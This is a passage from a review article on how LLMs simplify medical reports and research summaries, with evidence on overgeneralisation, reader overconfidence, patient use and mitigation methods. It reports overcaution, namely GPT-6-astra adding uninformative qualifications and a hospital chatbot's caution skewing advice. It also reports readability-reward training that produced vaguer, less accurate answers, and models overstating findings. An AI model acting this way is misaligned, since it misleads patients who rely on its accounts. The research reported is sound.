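Qwen replaced more of the original vocabulary and got slightly easier scores on most formulas, while Mistral stayed closer to the source. Githinji and colleagues credit Mistral's type of training for the better balance, but the two models also differ in maker, size and training data, and comparing one model of each type can't separate these possible causes. BERTScore also tends to be higher for text that keeps the original's words.

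The human experts beat both models on Dale-Chall, which checks words against a list of familiar ones. Their versions were also about 9% longer than the original, while both models cut the text by about 15%. The experts seem to have used the extra words to explain. No readers took part, so it isn't clear which approach helped readers more.

Where laypeople have rated versions by several models, the choice of model mattered much less than whether the text was simplified. In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, 21 laypeople gave GPT-4o's versions an average of 4.4 out of 5 for understandability, Llama-3-70b's 4.3, Mixtral-8x22B's 4.1 and the original reports 1.5. In *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models*, ten readers preferred the versions by GPT-5 and Grok-4 to the original forms and rated the two models about equally.

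Newer models show some signs of improvement. In Krenn and colleagues' review of education materials, experts judged a leaflet on childhood glaucoma understandable after GPT-4 had rewritten it, but not after GPT-3.5 or Bard had. All three models failed on a second topic, raised pressure around the brain.

Chan and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 in a test without readers, where both models summarised Cochrane abstracts with no information about the reader. The share of simplified claims that the abstract didn't support fell from 4.8% with GPT-4o to 2.4% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also covered more of the questions that readers had asked (43% against 35%). But research passages supported slightly fewer of its added explanations (64% against 67%), and its writing was further from the reading level of the websites people normally used. GPT-5.2 was also the judge, so it may have favoured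 its own style.

Better models may stop making false statements before they stop leaving out information. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared 75 answers about research papers from each of four models with experts' answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false statements, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash made two. But 64 to 68 of each model's answers left out something the experts had included, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most such answers.

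### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

The main evidence that newer models can be worse concerns overgeneralisation, or stating a finding more broadly than the original does. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from four older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Claude 2) and six newer ones tested in March 2025. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading medical and science journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

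Two coders read the conclusions of every original and every summary. They classed a text as broad if it described whole categories without a number ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense for a result, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective". A third coder, who didn't know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and largely agreed.

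One original study reported that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes but had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 rewrote this as a claim that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. This version left out the placebo, the dose, the 26 weeks and the body mass index result, and added safety to the conclusion.

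Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already had a broad conclusion. The table below shows how much higher that share was among their summaries, in percentage points.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | Not tested |
| LLaMA 2 | 31 | Not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 69 | 73 |
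| Claude 2 | −1 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |

Peters and Chin-Yee's widely quoted range of 26% to 73% covers the three worst models, ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek. LLaMA is the clearest evidence that a newer model did worse, because Peters and Chin-Yee ran both versions with the same settings and the excess more than doubled. OpenAI's models got steadily worse until ChatGPT-4.5, the most recent in the test, which did better than GPT-4 Turbo. Claude's figures also rose with each version, but no Claude model differed significantly from the original abstracts.

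Newer models are worse only in some families and some releases. None of the paper's statistical models compares older LLMs with newer ones directly. The paper also lists ChatGPT-4.5 among six LLMs whose output was significantly broader than the originals, but its p-value of 0.047 is above the researchers' corrected threshold of 0.025.

When the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero instead of 0.7, the odds of a broad conclusion fell by 76%. People who use a chatbot's website usually can't change this setting.

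Across the models, adding "do not introduce any inaccuracies" to the prompt made the odds of a broad conclusion 1.90 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this may resemble how telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they say they haven't tested the idea. The instruction backfired with most of the models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet went the other way and the study tried only one wording, so the result doesn't show that requests for accuracy always backfire.

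The researchers also compared the LLMs' summaries of the 100 full articles with expert summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the LLMs' summaries (3.06 to 7.70). That figure is an average across models. Converted from the published coefficients, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Claude, which had stayed closest to the abstracts, wasn't in this part of the study.

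### Is a broader claim an error?

In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the abstract is the most cautious part of a paper, so almost any attempt to interpret it counts as a fault. Grawitch also argues that researchers go much further in their own discussion sections, and that readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. Peters and Chin-Yee agree that broad claims can be justified, but they didn't check whether the ones in the summaries were.

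The published counts give this objection some support. For all four older models and every prompt, the number of summaries that newly broadened a conclusion equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense. A summary could therefore count as an overgeneralisation because of a change in tense. In summarising a coffee trial, for example, ChatGPT-3.5 changed "did not result in" more premature heartbeats to "does not significantly increase" them. That is a much smaller fault than the one in the dulaglutide summary, but both count equally in the headline rate.

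However, among the newer models, between 8% and 73% of summaries broadened a narrow conclusion, while only 0% to 7% narrowed a broad one. If the models were only paraphrasing loosely, these rates would be closer. A patient deciding about a drug can probably accept a summary written in the present tense, but needs to know who was studied and what the drug was compared with.

Rollwage, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, thought that more extensive prompt testing might have improved or clarified the results.

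### What newer models do with a claim

Nobody appears to have repeated the test on models released in 2026. Grawitch tried the test's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The broad claims didn't reliably appear, though he acknowledges that this is an anecdote.

Other work suggests that the tendency persists in newer models. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 often overstated the strength of evidence. Asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade improves arm function in muscular dystrophy, it noted that there were no randomised trials but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". *Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up to the summaries study, found that LLMs rated broad scientific claims more highly than laypeople or experts did, and that ChatGPT-5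 preferred them for reporting science, which may help explain why models make such claims.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) come closest to testing current models in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They had seven systems write research reports, then used LLMs to collect evidence for and against each main conclusion and to score how far it went beyond that evidence. On their largest set of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were at least materially overstated, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude had been the most careful family in 2025, but here OpenAI's models were. The tasks are too different to prove a reversal, since these reports combined many documents and weren't medical summaries. Still, a hospital shouldn't choose a model based on how its maker's earlier models performed.

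The newest OpenAI models may have the opposite fault, qualifying claims too much. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models paragraphs from computer science papers and asked them to make the text hold up under peer review. GPT-4o weakened or narrowed 15% of the original claims, and GPT-6-astra 38%. GPT-6-astra also retracted 7.9% of them, which GPT-4o almost never did. Checks of a further set of GPT-6-astra's rewrites against the full papers found that most of the retractions were justified, but that most of the qualifications the models added gave a careful reader no new information.

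None of the 12 models added unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish a paragraph, but GPT-6-astra added many when asked for scientific accuracy. In 2025, a request to avoid inaccuracies had the opposite effect on ChatGPT-4o. Nobody knows whether "explain this report in simple terms" is more like a request for polish or a request for accuracy. Too many caveats could also hurt patients, who may not be able to tell which one matters.

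Liao and colleagues had only four people read GPT-6-astra's text, all doctoral students in computer science. The students found the qualified versions harder to read but answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions. No one appears to have published a comprehension test with lay readers for the GPT-6 series, the Claude Fable 5 series or Gemini 4. The newest models tested this way are the GPT-5.2 versions that Alarifi and Chan used.

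### A head-to-head test

To find out whether newer models help more, researchers would need to change only the model. They could take a few dozen real documents, including discharge letters, scan reports and pathology reports, and have an early GPT-4, a mid-2025 model and two or three current ones rewrite each with the same short request. Each model should rewrite each document several times, since its output varies. The comparison should also include the original documents and plain versions written by a clinician. The clinician's versions would show whether models still have room to improve.

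People who haven't seen any of the new versions should write the questions from the original. Some questions should cover how certain a finding is, to whom it applies and what the patient should do under which condition. Each reader would see several documents, each in a different randomly chosen version, and the sample should include people who left school early. Clinicians who don't know which model wrote a text would count its omissions and unsupported additions, because a quiz can miss them.

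The test would need many readers. The confidence interval reported by Guidroz and colleagues implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. Given that spread, detecting a four-point difference between two models with 80% power would take roughly 570 people per model if each model had a separate group of readers, and detecting a two-point difference would take about 2,300. Having each reader see several models' versions would reduce these numbers.

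A cheaper first step is already possible, because Guidroz and colleagues published all 31 of their texts with the simplified versions and the questions. Someone could add a current model's versions and rerun the survey. Only five of the texts are biomedical, and a new model may have been trained on them, but it would be the first time lay readers had answered the same questions about an older and a newer model's versions of the same text.

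## Whether readers notice what is missing

Readers can't tell from a simplified report what the model left out. Patients could compare it with the original, but those who need a simplified version often can't follow the original. In practice, they have to suspect that there is more to know or talk to someone who has read the full report. Psychologists have found that easy text can make people less likely to do either.

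### The easiness effect

*The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which laypeople read arguments for scientific claims about medical issues. The researchers invented the claims so that readers would have no prior knowledge of them. One version of each text contained many technical terms and the other replaced them with familiar words, according to a later paper from the same group, *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021). After the easy version, readers agreed more with the claim, trusted their own judgement of it more and felt less need to ask an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect.

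Both versions covered the same complex issue, so readers had equally little basis for judging it. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) gives two possible explanations. People who can follow a simple account may conclude that the subject itself is simple, or the text may feel familiar, and therefore true, because it is easy to read.

The group then repeated the test with real articles for *When science becomes too easy* (2017). The 73 German participants each read four stories about a friend who wanted to know whether a health claim was true, for example that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each story came with a published article, two from sources for experts and two from the popular press, including the tabloid *Bild* (Fradera, 2017, *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*). After reading a popular article, participants believed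 the claim more, felt surer that they understood the issue and were less likely to say they needed an expert. The researchers said simplified accounts can give the impression of "a fairly complete picture of the issue at hand" (quoted in Times Higher Education, 2016, *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*).

In Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era*, a commentator objected that 73 people is a small sample, that the effect was moderate and that many findings in psychology don't replicate. The articles also differed in more than vocabulary, since a tabloid and a medical digest choose different details. Other groups have since found the effect too, but it may be weaker than its name suggests. In the 2025 experiment, from Cologne, 179 students watched animated summaries of four psychology studies, in either plain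 or scientific language, and rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Plain language | Scientific language | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I find the summary trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 | < 0.001 |
| I can judge whether the study is true | 3.52 | 3.11 | 0.027 |
| I can decide without more information | 3.14 | 2.92 | 0.19 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average viewer of the plain version still didn't feel able to judge the study. The plain version only reduced viewers' self-doubt, by about a third of a standard deviation. The last statement matters most for a patient deciding whether to call the doctor, but the difference on it could easily be due to chance.

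Warnings have done little to reduce the easiness effect. Some of the Cologne students first watched a 4.5-minute video that explained the effect and how to resist it, but their ratings were no different from the other students'. In earlier experiments, telling readers that a claim was controversial or a topic complex weakened the effect somewhat but didn't eliminate it.

Readers' prior beliefs also matter. In the 2021 experiment, which used 43 students convinced that people cause climate change, easy wording made a text more persuasive only when the text agreed with them. Patients usually hope for good news about a scan, so they may not question a simple, reassuring sentence. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was reading about their own health.

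The closest evidence on medical records is Cork and Hopcroft's survey of clinic letters, in which lay readers felt less need for a professional's explanation after reading ChatGPT-4's versions. This is a benefit if the new version is complete, but if it leaves out a repeat scan, readers may not seek the conversation that would have revealed the omission.

### Feeling better informed about a treatment app

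Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, tested simplification on 1,000 South Korean adults. Digital therapeutics are software products that treat a health condition, and the study used one for insomnia and one for nicotine dependence. GPT-4o rewrote each manufacturer's explanation for the reading level of a ten- or eleven-year-old. The 500 people in the insomnia experiment had at least mild symptoms, and the 500 in the nicotine experiment smoked at least five cigarettes a day.

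The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to the original text and half to GPT-4o's version. Before and after reading, participants rated how much they felt they knew about the product, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Product and text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia, simplified | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Insomnia, original | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Nicotine dependence, simplified | 1.30 | 1.55 |
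| Nicotine dependence, original | 1.32 | 1.35 |

People who read the manufacturers' texts felt hardly better informed afterward. Those who read GPT-4o's versions felt clearly better informed, though on average they still felt they knew little. Some of this gain may come from layout, because GPT-4o's versions had bold key terms and clearer paragraphs, while the originals were plain text.

Nobody tested what the participants knew, a limit Seo and colleagues acknowledge. Three psychiatrists checked that the simplified texts kept the original meaning, so the extra confidence may have been justified. But a text that left out who shouldn't use the product could have produced the same ratings. Seo and colleagues suggest that greater confidence could lead patients to take a more active part in their care, while researchers who study the easiness effect treat this confidence as a risk. Without a knowledge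 test, these experiments can't show which view better fits their readers.

### "Statins reduce cardiovascular events"

Linguists call that sentence about statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, a generic because it describes a whole category without a qualifier such as "some", "most" or "in this trial". Newer models from several companies often turned cautious findings into broad claims like this when they summarised research. Readers have trouble proving a generic wrong. Clelland and Haigh (2025) explain in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* that one counterexample disproves a statement about all women, but a generic about women can remain true despite exceptions.

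In *Generics in science communication*, Peters and colleagues compared how 192 laypeople and 240 experts read such claims. The laypeople had at most a bachelor's degree, and most of the experts worked in psychology or biomedicine. Each person read 18 conclusions from leading journals, some written as generics, some in the past tense and some with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests", and rated from 1 to 5 how widely each applied and how credible it was. The researchers also had ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rate the conclusions, 50 times each. The table shows how each group's ratings of the generic versions differed from the laypeople's.

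| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Scientists from other fields didn't differ significantly from laypeople, but there were few such scientists. The gaps between people were also modest, at half a point or less.

Across all groups, people and models together, a conclusion seemed narrower in the past tense ("reduced") than as a generic ("reduces"), by 0.36 points on average. Psychologists' ratings fell by about half a point more than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' by about a quarter of a point more. Clelland and Haigh, who tested laypeople, found no difference between the two forms. So a trained reader treats "reduced" as a statement about one study, but a lay reader may hardly notice the tense, and a patient probably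 won't notice the missing limit when a model changes "reduced" to "reduces".

Readers seem to prefer findings stated with their limits when they can compare versions side by side, but a patient given a single simplified text can't make that comparison. In one study, participants picked the best of four ways to report a finding about a treatment. Of these, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version 52% of the time, with the explanation in one answer that hedging can make the practical meaning harder for non-experts to interpret.

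### Wrong answers that look right

Readers also have trouble telling accurate medical answers from inaccurate ones. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 people without medical expertise to evaluate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online platform had written some of the answers, and an LLM had written the rest. Physicians had labelled each LLM answer as high or low in accuracy. The participants couldn't reliably tell the doctors' answers from the LLM's. They rated the inaccurate LLM answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were inclined to follow them.

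*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, describes a similar problem. Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete questions like those people ask when trying to diagnose themselves, then had experts and non-experts judge its 94 answers. Both groups considered the answer correct in only 31% of cases, and their judgements agreed in 34%.

In other experiments, covered in the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, participants said they would follow a chatbot's advice less readily than a physician's. This wariness does not necessarily help people find mistakes, because those who know that advice comes from a chatbot can distrust all of it, right or wrong.

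A preregistered experiment with 500 people supports this explanation. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), researchers told participants about the risks of using LLMs for health information. This lowered their trust, especially when the risks concerned health, but didn't make them more confident about when to rely on an LLM. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust without gaining that confidence.

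Answering a question is riskier than simplifying a report, because the model has no correct text to start from. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit from February 2025. Researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each and judged about half the answers inaccurate or incomplete. All five chatbots have had newer models since then. Researchers at Penn State found an error rate above 20% in LLMs' answers, roughly double that of physicians.

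But a patient with a simplified report soon asks the chatbot a question, often whether the finding is urgent. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for advice on when to seek care, cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergency scenarios and too much in 64.8% of scenarios that people could safely manage at home. These were written scenarios, and a real patient with chest pain might ignore a reassuring answer. A patient with a worrying line in a scan report may feel well and has less reason to ignore it.

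### How many people paste in their results

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed Americans between 24 February and 2 March. Of those who use AI for health information, 41% had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to get an explanation or advice. That is 13% of all US adults, or roughly 35 million people. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share was 19%, according to Medical Economics (2026).

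A growing number of people could do the same. In June 2026, KFF reported that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest increases among first-time users and people aged 45 and older, who tend to have more medical records to ask about.

Most people who ask chatbots about health are satisfied with the answers. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports for the Pew Research Center that nearly all of them find the information helpful, and that learning more about lab results is one reason they ask. In KFF's survey, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with answers about physical health, though only 19% were very satisfied. Satisfaction is poor evidence of accuracy when readers rate wrong answers as highly as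 a doctor's. Many people seem to know they could miss errors. In an earlier KFF poll, 56% of adults, and half of those who used AI, weren't confident that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's answers.

The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US physicians. Most accepted that patients ask AI general health questions, but nearly half said they would never want patients to use it to interpret radiology or pathology results.

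### What a case of harm could prove

Researchers have documented errors in simplified text far better than injuries caused by those errors. The radiologists who noticed the missing lymphangitis at the Royal Marsden were reviewing texts for a study, and no patient had to act on them. The October 2026 review cites the self-diagnosis experiment by Zada and colleagues only as evidence that AI output can mislead, because the experiment did not measure actual misdiagnoses or delays in treatment.

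A real case of harm from an omission would be hard to recognise. Suppose a patient's simplified report leaves out a recommended repeat scan, and doctors find a cancer two years later. To blame the simplified text, someone would need the saved chat, the original report, and good reason to think that the patient would otherwise have had the scan and that it would have found the cancer in time. Patients who never learn that they missed a scan can't report it. A shortage of published cases would therefore be weak evidence that simplified reports are safe.

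A single case is equally weak evidence of danger. With tens of millions of people uploading records, some will come to harm and others will benefit, and a case report can't show which is more common.

By contrast, Wu (2026), in *身体不适问AI？* ("Feeling unwell? Ask AI?"), an article in *China Youth Daily*, reports a case in which a chatbot may have helped a family notice a problem. A man in Wuhan whose mother was in respiratory intensive care uploaded her lab results because he wanted to understand the terms, and the chatbot told him that one value was at a critical level. He then consulted several doctors online, and the family had a firm diagnosis only after those discussions. He believes they might otherwise have missed it. His account is the only evidence, and the hospital's doctors may have known about the value. He has also seen different chatbots reach opposite conclusions from the same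 symptoms and results.

He protected himself by comparing chatbots and asking doctors, which most experiments don't let participants do. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026), a study of an online health community, criticises research for treating AI use as involving only one person and one system, and argues that who notices an error and who acts on it is a social question. A relative, a nurse or a stranger in a patient forum could spot an omission that the patient missed.

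The newspaper's own survey of 1,333 people found that 92% had asked AI about an illness or for medical advice, and 39.4% gave checking a doctor's diagnosis or prescription as a reason. About two-thirds of respondents were born in 1990 or later, so the figures don't represent China as a whole.

### Better to understand most of it than none

Supporters of simplification can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a patient who understands most of a report is better off than one who understands none. They have good evidence, since simplified documents more than halved the share of wrong answers in the Mainz study. Difficult text also doesn't reliably make readers cautious. The Duke patients thought they understood the original discharge summaries fairly well, but they got more than half the questions wrong.

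Easy text may also lead people to look for more information. The Cologne paper cites an experiment by Kerwer and colleagues in which readers of plain-language summaries were more confident about deciding without an expert, but more interested in seeing the full study. In the brain MRI trial, people who understood the report better were slightly more anxious, which gives little reason to think that understanding makes patients complacent.

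Understanding medical information could also help patients get more out of a consultation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) invited 5,960 US adults to use the Google Health app to prepare for an appointment. Those who used one of two agents built for this more often said they felt prepared and confident about what to ask than those who used a minimally prompted chatbot. Clinicians judged the conversations similarly safe in all three groups. But everyone talked to an AI, so the study can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, and participants answered the survey before they saw a doctor.

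*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, where the booking system encouraged patients to use a chatbot before their visit. The researchers thought the chatbot could help patients organise and describe their symptoms, but that its built-in caution about medicines could also lead it to give them advice that favoured tests over drugs. A patient could understand all of that advice without noticing that it favoured tests.

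Whether understanding "most of it" is enough depends on which part is missing. A patient who understands everything in a report about a lung nodule except the need for a repeat scan may miss the scan, while someone who understood nothing might have phoned the clinic. Most of the Munich patients with the standard report knew they hadn't understood it well, so they had a reason to ask.

The argument for partial understanding is therefore strongest for patients who will talk to a clinician anyway. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that many people who look up their symptoms online still treat physicians as the main authority. In KFF's survey, younger adults were more likely than older ones to ask AI about a health problem without seeing a doctor afterwards. Some of those who didn't see a doctor may have had only minor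 complaints.

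## Ways to simplify without losing precision

Hospitals can't rely on readers to notice what a simplified text leaves out, so they need another way to prevent or catch omissions. They can change what patients see, how the model writes, or how they check the result. Researchers have measured what people understood when testing definitions, side-by-side display and teach-back (asking patients to say the content back in their own words). They have tested example-based prompting only through ratings. The evidence on model training, automatic checkers and the other prompting methods comes only from comparing texts.

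### Keeping the original and explaining its terms

The most cautious method is to keep the clinician's text unchanged and add definitions of its terms. The definitions may be wrong, but no conditions are lost from the instructions.

Adding lay definitions of jargon can help readers understand medical records without changing the records' wording. *MedJEx* (2022), a paper on software that finds medical jargon, tested this with 14 paragraphs from patient records and multiple-choice questions written by physicians. Among Mechanical Turk workers, readers given definitions scored an average of 0.83 out of 1, against 0.76 for those without. In a group from a local hospital, the averages were 0.73 and 0.65.

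*Paper Plain* (August, 2022) kept the original text of a medical research paper and added definitions, short plain summaries of each section, and questions that led readers to the relevant passages. Readers with these additions found the paper easier to read than people with an ordinary PDF did, and understood it no worse.

The main test with an LLM dates from June 2023. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Patients Reading Clinical Notes*, Mannhardt, Bondi-Kelly and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 add up to five things to a breast cancer clinic note: a simplified version, definitions, common questions with answers, key information and a to-do list. They prompted GPT-4 to keep the names of medicines and diagnoses in the simplified version, and readers could switch between that version and the original at any time.

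The 200 participants, nearly all women and all aged 40 or over, each read three notes and answered four questions per note about what the patient should do next. They scored 54% with the original alone, 63% with the simplified version and definitions, and 61% with all five additions. The last three additions brought no measurable benefit. With all five, readers' ratings of their own understanding rose from 1.45 to 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 3, about a quarter of the scale, while their scores rose by seven percentage points.

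The additions helped most with real notes that patients donated, where scores rose from 45% to 54%. With notes that a clinician wrote for the study, the gain was smaller and could be due to chance. But clinicians who checked GPT-4's text found 82 errors, 28 of them potentially harmful, and all but one were in the additions to real notes. Definitions had the most errors, often because GPT-4 assumed a context. For example, it defined "lower outer quadrant" as a part of the breast, though the term also applies elsewhere in the body.

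Mannhardt and colleagues found no sign that errors lowered the scores, and suggest that access to the original note helped. But the errors affected the questions on only one note, so the study had little chance of detecting any harm. No group got the simplified version without the original, so the experiment can't show whether the original protected anyone. In interviews, seven breast cancer patients liked being able to switch back and check. Some noticed discrepancies, such as a medicine on the to-do list that the patient no longer took. They could spot these because they knew their own treatment, but someone newly diagnosed may not.

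The Emory app that RT Medical describes is the closest successor, but its pilot had no comparison group, so the 2023 experiment is still the better evidence.

### Showing the model four good examples

A prompt can include examples of the desired result. Reimann, Haug and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, tried this on 64 German reports from a clinic for older people at risk of falls. They ran Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on a single graphics card of their own. The prompt contained general instructions, four original texts paired with good simplified versions, and a blank template, which came last because models tend to follow the end of a prompt most closely. Gemma 3 followed the template every time.

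Two physicians filled in the same template for the same reports, 32 each. This makes the study one of the few to compare a model with clinicians who were also writing for patients. Raters who didn't know the author scored each version from 4 to 20:

| Raters | Physicians' versions | Gemma 3's versions |
|---|---|---|
| 64 lay people aged 65 to 91 | 15.0 | 17.3 |
| A sports scientist in geriatric care | 16.8 | 17.9 |
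| A geriatrician | 14.5 | 13.9 |

The geriatrician's preference could be due to chance, but both experts rated the physicians' versions as more complete. Those versions were also much longer, about 2,500 characters compared with 1,500, and Reimann and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of who wrote them.

The lay raters' preference is weak evidence of precision. They hadn't answered any questions on the content, and one of the four qualities they scored was how positive the text was, so a version that left out bad news could score well on that. The researchers also used software to compare the meaning of each version with the original. They counted Gemma 3 as equivalent to the physicians if its score was lower than theirs by no more than the two physicians' scores differed from each other. But a missing dose would barely change a similarity score for a whole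 document.

It is also unclear what the four examples contributed, because nobody ran the same prompt without them. Examples in a prompt don't always help. *LAMP-MedQA* (Johnson, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) had models answer patients' questions from discharge summaries, and adding one example made Qwen2.5 32B's answers slightly harder to read (grade 12.9, up from 11.6) but no more accurate.

### Highlighting first, and simplifying in two steps

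A New Jersey group has tested two ways to stop GPT-4o from losing content in discharge notes. Both tests involved only texts.

Dehkordi, Perl and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes*, marked the important phrases in the notes before giving the notes to the model. They started with the heart-related part of a standard medical vocabulary. Software extended it by joining neighbouring terms and attaching adjacent words, which produced phrases such as "normal ejection fraction". Reviewers, and later a neural network, rejected fragments such as "step down unit for further". The software then highlighted every listed phrase in a note in blue.

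On 15 cardiology notes, summaries of the highlighted text were 96% complete on average, 8% higher than summaries of the plain text, and they were more complete for 13 of the notes. There were too few factual errors to compare, two against three. Highlighting requires somebody to build a vocabulary for each specialty. The notes averaged only 320 words, while the New York discharge summaries that lost so much in GPT-4's versions averaged 1,520. Highlighting may work less well at that length, because most of a page could end up highlighted.

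*Enhancing patient Comprehension* (Dehkordi, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of simplifying highlighted notes with GPT-4o. The model either wrote a structured summary and then reworded it for a sixth-grade reader, or did both in one step. The two-step texts were more complete (82% against 76%) and easier to read (grade 7.7 against 10.7).

Most methods lose content as they improve readability, so an improvement in both is encouraging, and a second request to the model costs very little. Still, the better method lost more than a sixth of the content. If the summaries in the first step were about as complete as those in the highlighting experiment, most of that loss came from the rewording, though the comparison is loose because the notes may have differed. ChatGPT-4 scored how understandable the texts were, so this experiment didn't measure patient comprehension, despite its title.

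### Why training for readability cost accuracy

Developers can also train a model to write plainly. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, first tested 25 LLMs on 533 common health questions and found that most missed the sixth-grade level they were asked for. They then trained three small open models with a method in which a model writes several answers to each question, a formula scores them, and the training makes answers like the best-scoring ones more likely. The formula was:

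reward = −(α × |grade − 6| + β × share of medical terms + γ × trivial)

The grade is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, and the share of medical terms is the percentage of words that appear in a list of 2,058 medical terms. "Trivial" is 1 for an empty answer and 0 otherwise. The Greek letters are weights.

The reward formula does not depend on whether an answer is correct. Suppose two answers both have a grade of exactly 6. One names five types of cholesterol drug, and 5% of its words are medical terms. The other mentions only "pills" and uses no medical terms. The second gets the higher reward, even if it is false. Qiu and colleagues had no easy way to reward correctness because their 36,060 training questions came without reference answers.

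The trained models produced the kind of text the formula rewarded. When asked about cholesterol drugs, one still named statins but merged bile-acid sequestrants, fibrates, niacin and PCSK9 inhibitors into a single vague sentence.

To measure accuracy, the researchers gave each answer to GPT-4o mini as reference material and had it answer a multiple-choice question. If the answer had lost the relevant fact, GPT-4o mini should tend to choose wrongly. These are the shares it got right for two of the models:

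| Model and type of question | Original model | Asked for sixth grade | Trained with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, advice | 72.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 71.6% | 74.6% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, advice | 85.5% | 69.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, facts | 79.3% | 69.2% | 76.3% |

Training lowered accuracy in every row compared with the original model. For Qwen, however, asking for a sixth-grade reading level lowered it more. When asked, Qwen overshot to a grade of 3.6 on the advice questions, whereas the training reward penalised answers that were too simple as well as too hard. Accuracy seems to fall when any method is used to lower the grade without protecting the content.

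### A second model as checker

One remedy is to have another model check the content. In *LAMP-MedQA*, Qwen2.5 7B finds the answer to a patient's question in the discharge summary, a smaller model reviews it for accuracy, Qwen simplifies it, and the smaller model checks that the result reads below a tenth-grade level. The smaller model can send the text back up to three times at each check.

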